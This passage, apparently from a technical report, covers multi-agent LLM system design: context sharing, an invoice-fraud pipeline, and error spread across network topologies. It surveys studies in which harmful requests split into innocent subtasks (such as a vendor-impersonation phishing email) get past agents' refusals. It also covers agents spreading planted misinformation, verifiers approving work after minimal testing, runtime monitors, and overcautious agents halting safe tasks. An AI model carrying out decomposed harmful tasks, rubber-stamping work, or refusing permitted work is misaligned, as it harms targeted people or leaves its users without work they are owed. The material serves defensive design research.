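Even a well-placed checker depends on what the other agents send it, and in June 2025 two companies published what looked like opposite advice on this, a day apart. Cognition's advice, in Yan's (2025) *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, was to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". A trace is the complete record of what an agent read, considered and did. In Yan's example, agents are building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another makes a bird that doesn't move like the original, and a third has to combine them. Giving the first two agents the original request helps only a little, because in practice the request has usually developed over a long conversation. Even with full traces, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices as they make them, so Yan preferred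 a single agent working in sequence, with a second model to compress its history when the job is long.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends subagents to search and receives only their condensed findings. On the company's internal research test, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, it split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

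Anthropic and Yan disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic wrote that its design was a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context, such as most coding. Yan thought it reasonable to use a subagent just to answer a question. An agent can list a company's board members correctly without knowing about the other agents' lists, but code has to fit with choices made elsewhere.

The 90.2% is also poor evidence that condensed findings are enough. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. On a public web-research benchmark, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. When Kim and colleagues held the token budget equal on a related benchmark, the centralized team's advantage was 0.2%. The two studies used different models and questions, but much of Anthropic's gain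 probably came from using more tokens.

Anthropic reported that condensing caused problems. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 crisis in car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Findings also lost detail as they passed through the lead agent. As a remedy, the company had subagents save their full output to a file and send the lead agent a short reference to it, which keeps the message small and lets anyone who needs the original open it. Sending more was not always better, since early versions of the agents had distracted each other with constant updates.

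Cognition's position has since become more specific. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still wants only one agent to write, but describes a review agent that finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes the company's coding agent proposes, about 58% of them severe. Yan reports that the review agent worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand, and offers two explanations. A reviewer that has not seen the instructions has to work backward from the code, so it may question something that the user wrongly asked for. It also has much less text to work from, and models reason less well as their context grows. The coding agent, which knows what the user wanted, then decides which objections to act on.

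Yan recommends the reverse for an agent that asks a stronger model for advice. The agent should share its entire context, because it may not know which part matters. If a file is missing, the adviser will usually guess, but it should tell the agent to read the file and ask again.

In a January 2026 guide, Anthropic took a similar view of verifiers, saying that they need the finished work, clear criteria and the tools to test it, but not the history of how another agent produced it. Anthropic also warned in the guide that a separate code reviewer doesn't know what the programmer tried and rejected. The two pieces of advice are consistent if the criteria are enough to judge the work. A verifier can run a test suite without knowing why the code was written as it was, but it needs that history to judge whether an odd choice was deliberate.

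Verifiers need clear criteria because they take shortcuts. The most common problem Anthropic found with them was that they approved work after running only one or two tests that passed. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) adds that a verifier told only to check whether something is good will approve whatever it gets.

These accounts come from companies describing their own products. Yan doesn't report how many bugs the reviewer found when it did share context, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Still, two competitors that began with different advice now agree that how much to share depends on the receiver's task. An agent that continues or advises on someone's work needs the history, while one that tests the work needs the work itself and a standard to test it against.

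Banu states the same idea more formally. A summary can never contain more information about a result than its sender had, but it loses nothing that matters if it keeps everything the next step depends on. The smudged invoice's record left out the doubts, which the next step depended on.

### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Giving agents a channel doesn't guarantee that they will use it to pass on what others need. Psychologists test for this with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Everyone in a group receives a common set of facts, and each person also gets a few that nobody else has. The common facts favor a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the rest. In the original experiment, students choosing among candidates for student president could discuss anything they liked, but groups often settled on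 the candidate favored by the facts everyone had.

The duplicate invoice makes a good hidden-profile task for agents. All of them know that the supplier is reliable, the amount is right and the order has $12,400 still open, which favors paying. The other facts are spread out:

- The first reader knows that the last digit could be a 1.
- The second reader knows that this supplier's clerk often sends scans of old invoices.
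- The matcher knows that the second delivery isn't due until next month.
- The checker knows that the company paid invoice 4471 last week.

None of these facts is a strong reason to stop the payment, but together they make a duplicate very likely.

A designer should run each such case three ways: with one agent that has all the facts, with separate agents that can message each other freely, and with separate agents that must fill in a field for doubts. Suppose the single agent stops 95 of 100 duplicates, the agents with an open channel stop 60, and the agents with the required field stop 90. The model can evidently reason from the facts, so the agents with the open channel stop 35 fewer duplicates because they fail to pool what they know. Requiring the field recovers 30 of those 35. If the single agent also stopped only 60, more communication would not help, and the company would need a better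 model or clearer rules.

Cognition has seen this kind of failure in its own product. Yan reports that an agent managing others tends to act as if they had the same information it has. The managed agents don't, by default, report discoveries that other agents could use, which he attributes to models never having trained in settings where they needed to. Cognition had to work on each problem separately, and Yan still lists as unsolved how an agent should raise a discovery that ought to change what its sibling agents are doing. He gives no failure rates, and a product report is weaker evidence than a controlled hidden-profile test. But his report suggests that connecting the agents was easier than getting them to share what the others needed.

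A coordinator only partly solves the problem. If one agent reviewing a program finds a login flaw that affects another agent's assessment of the program's structure, the coordinator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. Anthropic observes that important details often disappear after several such handoffs. Its alternative is a shared store that every agent can read and write. Findings then reach all agents at once, but agents may duplicate work or keep replying to each other's notes without making progress, so the system needs a rule for when to stop. An agent that doesn't recognize its doubt as useful won't write it in the store either.

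Kim and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on when pooling information helps. They sampled ten lines of reasoning before agents coordinated and ten after, to estimate how uncertain the agents were about succeeding at a task. In financial analysis and office work, the drop in uncertainty closely tracked the team's advantage over a single agent (a correlation of 0.71). In Minecraft crafting, where the agents could all see the same inventory, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Agents with the same facts have little to gain from a discussion, so a designer should first list what each agent knows that the others don't.

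### What the invoice checker needs

The reader could send the checker, through the matcher, its result, its doubts, the source document and its reasoning. These have different effects in the case of the smudged invoice.

| What the checker gets | What it can do | Main risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result: number 4477, $12,400 | Look up 4477 and find nothing | Approves the duplicate | Always send |
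| Doubts: "last digit 1 or 7, possible copy" | Look up 4471 as well and find the payment | Too many doubts to take seriously | Always send |
| Source: the scan itself | Read the digit again | Text planted by an outsider | Keep with the readers, who can reread it |
| Reasoning: why the reader chose 7 | Find a flaw in the argument | Adopts the reader's mistake | Log it for later review |

The checker is closer to Cognition's reviewer than to an agent asking for advice. It has to test the record, and the reader's argument for a 7 could lead it to see a 7 too. If the reader shares a doubt instead, the checker learns where to look without being led to a conclusion. Showing the checker the reasoning might still help, since the coordinators in the study by Kim and colleagues cross-checked their workers' reasoning steps and had the fewest omissions. But the study didn't compare them with coordinators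 that saw only results and doubts, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning helped.

If the checker still doubts a number, it can use the source to request that number again without opening the scan. The reader that has not yet seen the document can then read only that field and return the digits. This keeps the supplier's text on the intake side of the boundary.

Suppose that 12 of the company's 12,000 invoices a year have a misread number that would lead to a second payment of $12,400. A checker that sees only the results stops 30% of these errors and misses an average of 8.4 a year. If the agent reading the invoices notes a doubt in 10 of the 12 cases, and the checker stops 90% of those and 30% of the other two, it misses only 2.4. A boundary that hid the doubts from the checker would therefore let through six more wrong payments a year, which would cost the company $74,400, or $6,200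 a month.

But the reader will also flag some correct records as doubtful. If it does so for 5% of invoices, and each takes $5 of someone's time to resolve, the cost is about $3,000 a year. On these figures, the doubt field would pay for itself even if every invoice were flagged, provided the checker still caught 90% of the bad ones. It probably wouldn't, because a doubt that appears on every record carries no information, and the checker would go back to stopping about 30%. The reader should therefore identify the uncertain invoice field and list the other possible values, and leave the doubt field blank when it has no specific alternative.

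The checker also needs specific instructions, because if it is told only to "make sure this invoice is valid," it is likely to approve the invoice before checking it thoroughly. For each invoice, it should search the supplier's paid invoices for every possible reading of the number, compare the order and amount with earlier payments, and record which searches it ran.

The company can test this by adding a few known duplicates each month, with payments to them blocked. If the checker approves them despite receiving the readers' doubts, the criteria or the model needs work. If the readers' logs contain doubts that are missing from the records, the handoff is losing them. If the checker stops the duplicates that came with a noted doubt but approves most of the others, it depends too heavily on the reader to catch the reader's own mistakes, and giving it more of the reader's notes would not help.

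## Deciding how much of the whole task each agent sees

The checker now receives the readers' doubts, so it can test an invoice number, but it may still be unable to tell that a payment makes no sense. Suppose someone in purchasing updates a supplier's bank account after receiving a letter that seems to come from the supplier. The next day, an invoice arrives asking for payment within a day for a delivery not due until next month. Together, the new account, the short deadline and the early invoice suggest that a fraudster is impersonating the supplier, although each could be innocent on its own. In the pipeline, the payer's software holds the new account number, a reader saw the deadline, and the matcher has the delivery date, so no agent has enough information to object.

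Showing every agent everything would solve this but conflict with least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes as the rule that each part of a system should have only the privileges it needs for its stated function. The rule is hard to apply to a language model, which, unlike an ordinary program, has no single function. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends the rule from tools to information, so that a designer also limits how much data a tool returns to the model. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes a "data minimizer", a component that controls what passes from a long-lived agent's memory to the agent doing a particular task.

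Agents share far more than they need to when nothing limits them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. In the paper's tests of five older models, messages between agents exposed private data the task didn't require in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for final answers. The paper counts unnecessary sharing between agents as a leak even if the data never leaves the company, so the figures measure exposure rather than harm.

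### One request, six designs

The best evidence on the danger of showing each agent only a small part of the task comes from *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, by Hagag, Anderson and colleagues. They acted as a malicious user and gave harmful tasks to 13 system designs that divided the work differently. The tasks included 100 browser tasks such as phishing and fraud, 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 desktop tasks. The table shows how often GPT-4o, their main model, completed the harmful task in six of the designs.

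| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator with one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star with two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In one browser task, the user wants an email that impersonates a vendor to get confidential project details. A single agent refuses the task. In the star arrangement, the coordinator tells one specialist to fill in the address, then the subject, then the body, and tells another to click "send". Each specialist starts with an empty context and sees only its own instruction. None of them refuses, and the email goes out.

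Agents in the mesh could see the goal, which may be why they refused more often on browser tasks. In the code chain, the agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in that order, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the second agent. Both explanations suggest that the risk depends on how much of the original objective each agent sees. This is Hagag and colleagues' interpretation, and they have not isolated the effect from the other differences between their designs and environments.

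Some of their results don't fit the explanation that agents refuse less because they see only part of the task. The star's coordinator sees the whole request, just as a single agent does. Yet on browser tasks, the system refused at the planning stage 75% of the time with a single agent, 94% with a coordinator and one executor, and 45% with a coordinator and four specialists. In the code star, specialists refused 32% of requests after the coordinator had delegated them, so a fragment is sometimes enough to reveal the harm.

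The designs also rank differently across environments. The star was the worst of the three topologies for browser tasks and the best for code. The desktop results are based on very few cases, since 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven.

Shared memory, which let every agent see the others' actions and reasoning, made little difference to safety. Compared with private memory, it raised harmful completion in four of the six combinations of topology and environment, lowered it in one and left one unchanged. (The paper's text reports two increases and three cases of no effect, apparently because it disregards changes of one or two percentage points.) The largest change was 6.3 points, in the star topology in the code environment. In the mesh topology in the browser environment, shared memory raised success on legitimate tasks from 81% to 98%, while harmful completion rose from 7% to 8%. Shared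 memory may therefore be worth having, but a designer shouldn't count on it for safety.

The study covers only users who ask for harm directly. It doesn't test instructions planted by outsiders, or designs with a dedicated checker or monitor. Honest people run the invoice pipeline, and the pipeline has a checker, so the company can't use these percentages to estimate its risk.

### What a list of steps leaves out

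Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, came closer to isolating the mechanism. Their users make innocent requests, and the danger lies in what the agent finds along the way, such as an email with a malicious script attached. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful on 73.0% of the 300 tasks when working alone, and on 92.7% when it carried out steps assigned by a GPT-5 coordinator. (A task counted as harmful if any of three runs went wrong.)

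The researchers then took 43 tasks that Claude had consistently refused when working alone but never refused in the team. Claude did harm on 27.9% of them when given the original instruction again, and on 79.1% when given all of the coordinator's subtasks joined into one list.

Claude could see every step in that list, but it didn't know the user's purpose and couldn't work it out from the steps. When the researchers asked Claude to reconstruct the original instruction and used its answer as the new request, harm rose to 86.1%. They had picked tasks where the team did much worse than the single agent, so the increase from 73.0% to 92.7% is a better guide to the usual size of the effect.

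The coordinator also refused more tasks when the subtasks were larger. It refused 5 of 80 tasks when each subtask could take at most two actions, and 15 of the 80 when it had to hand over the whole job at once. Writing out a complete plan probably made the danger easier to notice, though the coordinator still accepted most of the tasks.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, found that just being able to delegate can make a model less likely to refuse. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 40.8% of 49 hazardous requests when alone, but only 10.2% when it could pass them to a subordinate. The share of tasks carried out in full rose from 30.6% to 77.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share fell from 20.4% to 4.1%, so delegation doesn't always make things worse.

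This experiment probably overstates the increase, for two reasons. The coordinators were under pressure to finish, and removing that pressure lowered DeepSeek's rate to 46.9%. The measure also counts cases where the subordinate fully carried out an instruction from which the coordinator had already removed the harmful part. Still, a warning may not be enough to make up for a subordinate's narrow view. Telling DeepSeek's subordinate to decline clearly harmful requests reduced full execution only from 77.6% to 67.3%.

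### Harm that no single piece contains

A company might instead screen each subtask for harm. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) split harmful tasks into parts, and three models built to detect unsafe requests judged about 97% of the parts harmless. All seven agents they tested refused less often when the task arrived in parts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group of attackers used this weakness. The group, which Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored, got Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations, partly by giving it small, innocent-looking tasks without the full context.

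Private information can leak in the same way. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which one agent matches customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third handles insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring his heart at home. Working separately, agents built on two of the three models tested blocked only 31–39% of such sensitive queries. When these agents pooled their records of who had asked what, and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86–90%. They still kept their databases separate, so agents can sometimes detect a harmful combination of answers while sharing much less than everything they know.

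An agent that sees the whole task can also cause harm. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on ordinary office tasks in which two facts are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, a colleague asks for a spa booking for Mei Lin. One page says the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another says that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi opened the page with the personal fact in at least 99.3% of runs, but carried out the harmful request in 17.5–91.6%, depending on the model and its settings. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the conflict, they did so in 1.1–22.0% of runs.

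The wording and location of the warning both mattered. With reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rate fell from 78% to 56% when it was told to look for anything unsafe, and to 7% when the warning stated the specific danger. When the same specific warning appeared in an email the agent read on screen, the rate was 58%. An agent therefore benefits most from having the relevant facts side by side in its own instructions.

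### Whether stronger models make the choice matter less

Stronger models seem to complete few openly harmful requests, however the work is divided among agents. Hagag and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of harmful code tasks in any design. Qwen3-VL, a weaker model, completed 9% of the browser tasks alone and 40% with two specialists. GPT-5.4 did worse on the desktop, where it completed 11.4% of harmful tasks alone, 15.9% with one executor and 6.8% with four specialists. Those percentages represent five, seven and three tasks out of 44, so they are weak evidence about which design is safest.

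Cautious agents can also fail to finish safe tasks. In the spa-style tasks, recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but they finished only 24–84% of the matching safe tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never completed a harmful booking, but it stopped on 21% of the safe ones. A company that upgrades its payment agent might see fewer wrong payments but more late ones.

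A better model also can't use a fact it never receives. If the payer can't find out whether the goods have arrived, it can either trust the approval or hold payments without a good reason.

### Three ways to widen the view

A designer can give every agent the full objective and case file, attach a short statement of purpose to each subtask, or give one reviewer the full view. To compare costs, suppose a company handles 1,000 invoices a month and pays $3 per million tokens. Suppose also that the full file for an invoice is 8,000 tokens, a statement of purpose is 100 tokens, and each agent reads its text once.

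| Who sees more | Monthly token cost | Who sees private details | Who reads outsiders' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six agents get the full file | $144 | Everyone | Everyone, including the payer |
| All six agents get a statement of purpose | $1.80 | No one new | Only the two readers |
| One added reviewer gets the full file | $24 | The reviewer as well | The readers and the reviewer |

Even if agents reread the file ten times, the most expensive option costs $1,440 a month, far less than a few wrong payments of $12,400. The stronger objections are privacy and exposure, since the agent that controls the bank account reads a supplier's own words.

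A statement of purpose is easy to provide, contains nothing private, and gives an agent the reason for the work, which the list of steps in Ding and colleagues' experiment did not. But it can't supply missing facts. An agent told to "pay only for goods received" still needs to know whether the goods arrived.

A reviewer can combine facts that are split among the other agents. It shouldn't be the coordinator, because the coordinators in these studies often became less willing to refuse once they had specialists or subordinates. The reviewer should be able to hold a payment but not approve or change one. Text planted in the file could then make it hold a good payment or overlook a bad one, but couldn't make it send money. None of these experiments tested such a reviewer, so the company would have to measure how many bad payments it catches.

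### What the payer should see

The payer needs enough to recognize a payment that makes no sense, without the emails and PDFs. For the suspicious invoice, ordinary code could put these lines in its instructions:

- **Purpose:** pay suppliers once, for goods the company ordered and received
- **Payment:** $12,400 for invoice 4502, approved by the checker
- **Goods:** not received, due next month
- **Bank account:** changed yesterday
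- **Deadline:** tomorrow, although this supplier usually allows 30 days

The goods and account lines come from the company's own records, and the deadline is a date the reader entered in a fixed field. The payer doesn't need the supplier's explanation for the rush, the readers' notes or other suppliers' prices. The earlier limits on the payer's software wouldn't stop this fraud, because the amount is still open on the order and the false account is already in the supplier file.

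Suppose the company faces four such frauds a year, each for $12,400. A payer that sees only the approved record stops 10% of them, one that sees the five lines stops 70%, and one that sees the whole file stops 75%. The expected losses are $44,640, $14,880 and $12,400 a year. The five lines save $29,760 a year, and the whole file saves only another $2,480. If a planted instruction got one extra $12,400 payment through every five years, it would cancel that last gain.

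The payer will also hold some good payments. If it held one in five, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with safe bookings, and each hold took $5 of someone's time to resolve, the holds would cost $12,000 a year. The five lines would still be worth having, though suppliers might complain about the delays. Code can reduce holds by handling the combinations the company already knows about, such as a recent account change with no goods received, and leaving the payer to look for others.

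To test this, the company should write pairs of cases that differ in one fact, such as whether the goods have arrived, and run both with payments switched off. If the payer approves both, it is either missing the fact or ignoring it, and the company can check its instructions to see which. If it holds both payments, it is reacting to something the two cases share, and more context may not help. The company should also run the cases through a single agent that has all the facts, as in the test with duplicate invoices. If that agent tells the cases apart and the pipeline doesn't, the payer needs another line in its instructions.

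## Deciding how many agents may talk to one another

The payer now gets five lines about each payment, and the checker gets the readers' doubts. The company still has to decide which agents may message which others. Each extra link gives correct facts another route to the agents that need them, but it also gives mistakes another way to spread. Researchers have used the mathematics of epidemics to work out when mistakes will multiply.

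### How an error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through rounds of messages. An agent has adopted the claim once its output states it or relies on it. Three numbers determine how the claim spreads at first:

- **β** is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to another agent that hears from it, in one round.
- **δ**, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether it rechecks the claim, forgets it or accepts a correction.
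- **ρ**, the spectral radius, depends only on who hears from whom.

ρ can be calculated by giving every agent a positive number, then repeatedly replacing each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it hears from. ρ is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. In a mesh of six, every agent hears from five others, so ρ is 5. In a star of six, the center hears from the five other agents, and each of them hears only from the center. The numbers therefore grow fivefold every two rounds, so ρ is √5, or about 2.24.

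β can be high even when agents rarely go wrong by themselves. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, found that agents did harm on 0–5% of normal tasks, but on 40–95% when they took over work that was already heading toward it.

If sᵢ is the chance that agent i holds the claim, its chance in the next round is

new sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

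where the product covers every agent j that i hears from. The first term is the chance that the agent had the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not have the claim and at least one other agent passed it on. Early in the spread all these chances are small, so the equation is close to

new sᵢ ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ + β × (sum of the sⱼ)

Repeatedly summing over neighbors multiplies the total by ρ each round, so the error is multiplied by 1 − δ + βρ. The error spreads when this factor is greater than 1, which means **βρ > δ**. The same condition applies to epidemics on networks, and *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) traces it to a 2003 paper.

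### Four layouts for six agents

Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025 to a mesh. The table applies these values to four layouts with two-way links, and the error starts with one reader in each. The coordinator is at the center of the star, and the reader and the payer are at opposite ends of the chain. The last two columns come from running the full equation for three rounds.

| Layout | Links | ρ | βρ | Agents with the error | Chance the payer has it |
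|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 15 | 5.00 | 1.85 | 5.7 | 94% |
| Two groups of three, joined by one link | 7 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 3.0 | 5% |
| Star | 5 | 2.24 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 32% |
| Chain | 5 | 1.80 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0% |

All four layouts are far above the threshold. Even in the chain, βρ is 27 times δ. Getting below the threshold would require a ρ under 0.07, but two agents joined by a single two-way link already have a ρ of 1. Removing links slows the error down, which gives someone time to notice it, but only better checking can stop it.

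How well agents must check for errors depends on the layout. With β at 0.37, an error in the chain would die out if agents dropped it at least 67% of the time each round. In the mesh it would keep growing even if every agent dropped it every round, because they would catch it from one another again. Suppose better checking lowered β to 0.1 and raised δ to 0.3. Errors would then die out in the two-group layout, the star and the chain, where βρ would be 0.24 or less, but not in the mesh, where it would be 0.5. Removing links therefore helps a company more if its agents already check well.

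### What the fitted values measure

The table probably makes the mesh look worse than it is, because it uses one β for every layout. Xie and colleagues fitted β separately for each layout and got 0.67 for a star, 0.92 for a chain and 0.37 for a mesh. With the five agents they used, ρ is 2 for the star and 4 for the mesh, so βρ is nearly the same for both (1.34 and 1.48). β may be lower in a mesh because each agent reads four messages at once and is influenced less by each one.

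The test also used a random codeword instead of an actual error, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword. An agent has no reason to correct a meaningless tag, so the low δ could simply reflect the choice of test. The researchers partly addressed this objection by fitting the same equation to runs with false claims, though the fit was less close. Recovery was again very low, between 0 and 0.02. But β was 0.47 in one star-shaped system and 0.22 in another, and the false claim ended up in the final work of nearly every run in the first and 42% of runs in the second. The two systems had the same topology but different software, so a designer can't determine β from the topology alone.

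The threshold also fails to account for errors that spread through networks without loops, where ρ is always 0. In a one-way chain, for example, each agent's number moves along the line and drops off the end. By the formula, an error can never multiply there, yet the codeword test used such a chain and 92% of its agents ended up with the codeword. An error can reach the end of a chain without multiplying, as long as it survives each handoff. At a β of 0.92, a claim that passes once from reader to matcher to checker to payer has a 78% chance of arriving (0.92³).

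### Does a middling number of links work best?

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the trade-off between containing errors and spreading correct answers. Six GPT-3.5 agents answered multiple-choice questions in communication layouts ranging from a chain to a full mesh. For each layout, the researchers took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and counted how often the group's answer changed. They repeated the test with 500 questions that the group had answered incorrectly, this time giving one agent the right answer.

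A wrong answer had up to 19% less influence in the chain than in the full mesh, but a right answer had 10.5% more influence in the full mesh. The groups were most accurate with a moderate number of links, and two methods that prune links automatically did no better than random layouts of moderate density. Shen and colleagues suggest giving accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few.

These results come from a model that is several generations old, and the percentages are hard to interpret. The measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so the raw gap between chain and mesh was probably larger. Each layout also had its own set of questions, as *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out. None of the layouts had loops, so ρ was 0 for all of them, and the epidemic threshold can't explain why density mattered. A more likely explanation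 is the number of separate routes from one agent to the final answer.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a middling number of links between agents might be best. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and takes a majority vote among its own answer and those of the agents it is linked to. With two links it is right 89.6% of the time, and with four, 94.2%. A fifth link adds no accuracy, because it makes the number of votes even and a coin toss settles the ties. Now suppose that an agent holding an error spreads it to an average of 0.3 agents per link before correcting itself. With two links per agent, each error produces 0.6 new ones and dies out. With four, it produces 1.2 and grows. On these numbers, a company would have to accept 89.6% accuracy rather than 94.2% to keep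 errors from multiplying.

Their experiment tested only the harm from extra links. Six instances of grok-4.3 answered 36 invented questions, and one of them started with a false answer. With two, four and five links per agent, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbors adopted the false answer immediately. On the 12 questions the researchers followed to the end, the error spread to 20%, 33% and 33% of the other agents. One in three exposed agents adopted the error in every layout, but the set-up guaranteed this because each agent saw a stated reliability for its own source and for its neighbor's report, and followed the higher one in all 420 decisions.

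Niu and colleagues found no sign that an intermediate density of links was best. They did not measure how much the same links improved accuracy, so their result doesn't contradict the one from 2025. It supports the simpler point that each link gives errors another way to spread. In their theory, if an agent divides a fixed budget of messages among its recipients, extra links no longer affect whether an error starts to grow. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) instead caps how many messages each agent receives per round, and reports that accuracy stayed high as the number of agents grew.

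Newer studies support the benefit of letting agents communicate directly. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) planted facts in one agent's material and checked whether they reached other agents. With GPT-4.1 mini, 96–100% of the facts survived when agents could send them directly, compared with 78% and 50% in two layouts where other agents had to forward them. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimated from records of research agents that each extra layer of summarizing loses about 45% of the findings. Some of those findings were surely not worth keeping, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often an agent would lose an important doubt. The paper also notes that layers help contain errors, because an error in a lower agent's context usually disappears when that agent finishes.

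### Where the error starts

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *NetSafe* that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. They connected five honest agents with one that spread misinformation, all built on GPT-4o-mini, and let them talk for ten rounds. The honest agents' accuracy on true-or-false statements fell from 95.0% to 66.8% in a star network and from 93.5% to 84.2% in a chain.

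The paper's results don't fit this conclusion well. The full mesh finished at 80.4%, well above the star. It also beat the star on commonsense questions and was the best of the five layouts on math problems. The paper's network measures imply that the "star" was a hub with a ring of links around it, and that the attacker was at the hub. In the chain, the attacker was at one end. The layouts therefore differed in the attacker's position as well as the number of links, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

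The attacker's position in the network seems to explain more. Eigenvector centrality scores an agent by its links, giving more weight to links with well-connected agents. Across the five layouts, the higher the attacker's score, the lower the final accuracy on both the true-or-false and the commonsense questions, apart from one tie between layouts. Yu and colleagues counted this measure as a failure because it correlated negatively with accuracy, but a more central attacker should lower accuracy. The score did not predict accuracy on the math problems, where all five layouts finished within three points of one another.

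Other experiments also found that bad information spreads further when it starts with a well-connected agent. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in two star-shaped systems. The notice reached every agent when it started with the coordinator, but when it started with a worker, 9.7% of agents adopted it in one system and 15.9% in the other. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports, from experiments with Gemini-3.5-Flash, that false claims from central agents spread faster and further than those from agents at the edge. Designers of an invoice pipeline should therefore keep the agents that open outside documents at the edge, and take the most care over what the best-connected agent reads.

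### Cutting links and blocking claims during a run

A designer can leave some links to be decided while the agents are running. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that inspects a network after each round. It builds a graph of what each agent wrote and to whom, and a small neural network trained on earlier attacks marks the agents that look compromised. The monitor then cuts those agents' outgoing links for the next round, so they can still receive messages but can't send them to other agents.

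When DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star answered general-knowledge questions, 6.7% of their answers were wrong or malicious at the start of an attack. After three rounds, the share was 45.8% without the monitor and 7.3% with it. A monitor trained on groups of eight agents also worked on much larger groups, reducing the share of compromised agents from 50.8% to 11.5% in a group of 65. But when the attack came through a tool and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, results were worse with the monitor in all four layouts, by 3 to 8 percentage points.

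Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor acts only after an attacker has compromised some agents. It can also cut off the wrong agent, since an honest agent repeating a false claim may look much like the agent that introduced it. *INFA-Guard* (2026) tries to distinguish the two. *Airlock* (2026) traces an alert back through the agents to find its origin. In all 36 runs with a single alert, it ranked the agent that showed the problem as the top suspect and the true origin second.

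Pruning suits a network in which several agents do similar work. If the monitor cut off one invoice reader, the other could take over, but if it cut off the matcher, no invoice would reach the payer. Stopping every payment may be the right response to an attack, but a false alarm would stop them all too.

Xie and colleagues block individual claims rather than links between agents. Their software breaks each message into short statements and compares them with a record of statements it has already confirmed. It passes on statements that follow from the record and sends back those that contradict it, with the evidence and a request to rewrite the message. The lightest mode passes on all other statements with a warning that they are unconfirmed. The middle mode checks them if they come from an influential agent, and the strictest mode checks them all.

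On average, the lightest mode kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% of runs and the strictest in 94%, compared with about 2% without any defense. The "at least 89%" in the paper's summary refers to these averages, and the worst single setting reached only 58.3%. The strictest mode used 57,600 tokens per safely completed task, nearly three times the lightest mode's 21,200. At $3 per million tokens, 1,000 invoices a month would cost about $173 with the strictest mode and $64 with the lightest, if an invoice took as much work as one of the paper's tasks.

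Most of the improvement came from blocking the flagged claims. When the researchers left the detection in place but let those claims through, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean. They also tested a guard that rejected suspicious handoffs between agents. It kept the claim out of 76% of results, but only 16% of runs ended with a result that was both clean and usable, because stopping a whole handoff also stops the legitimate work in it.

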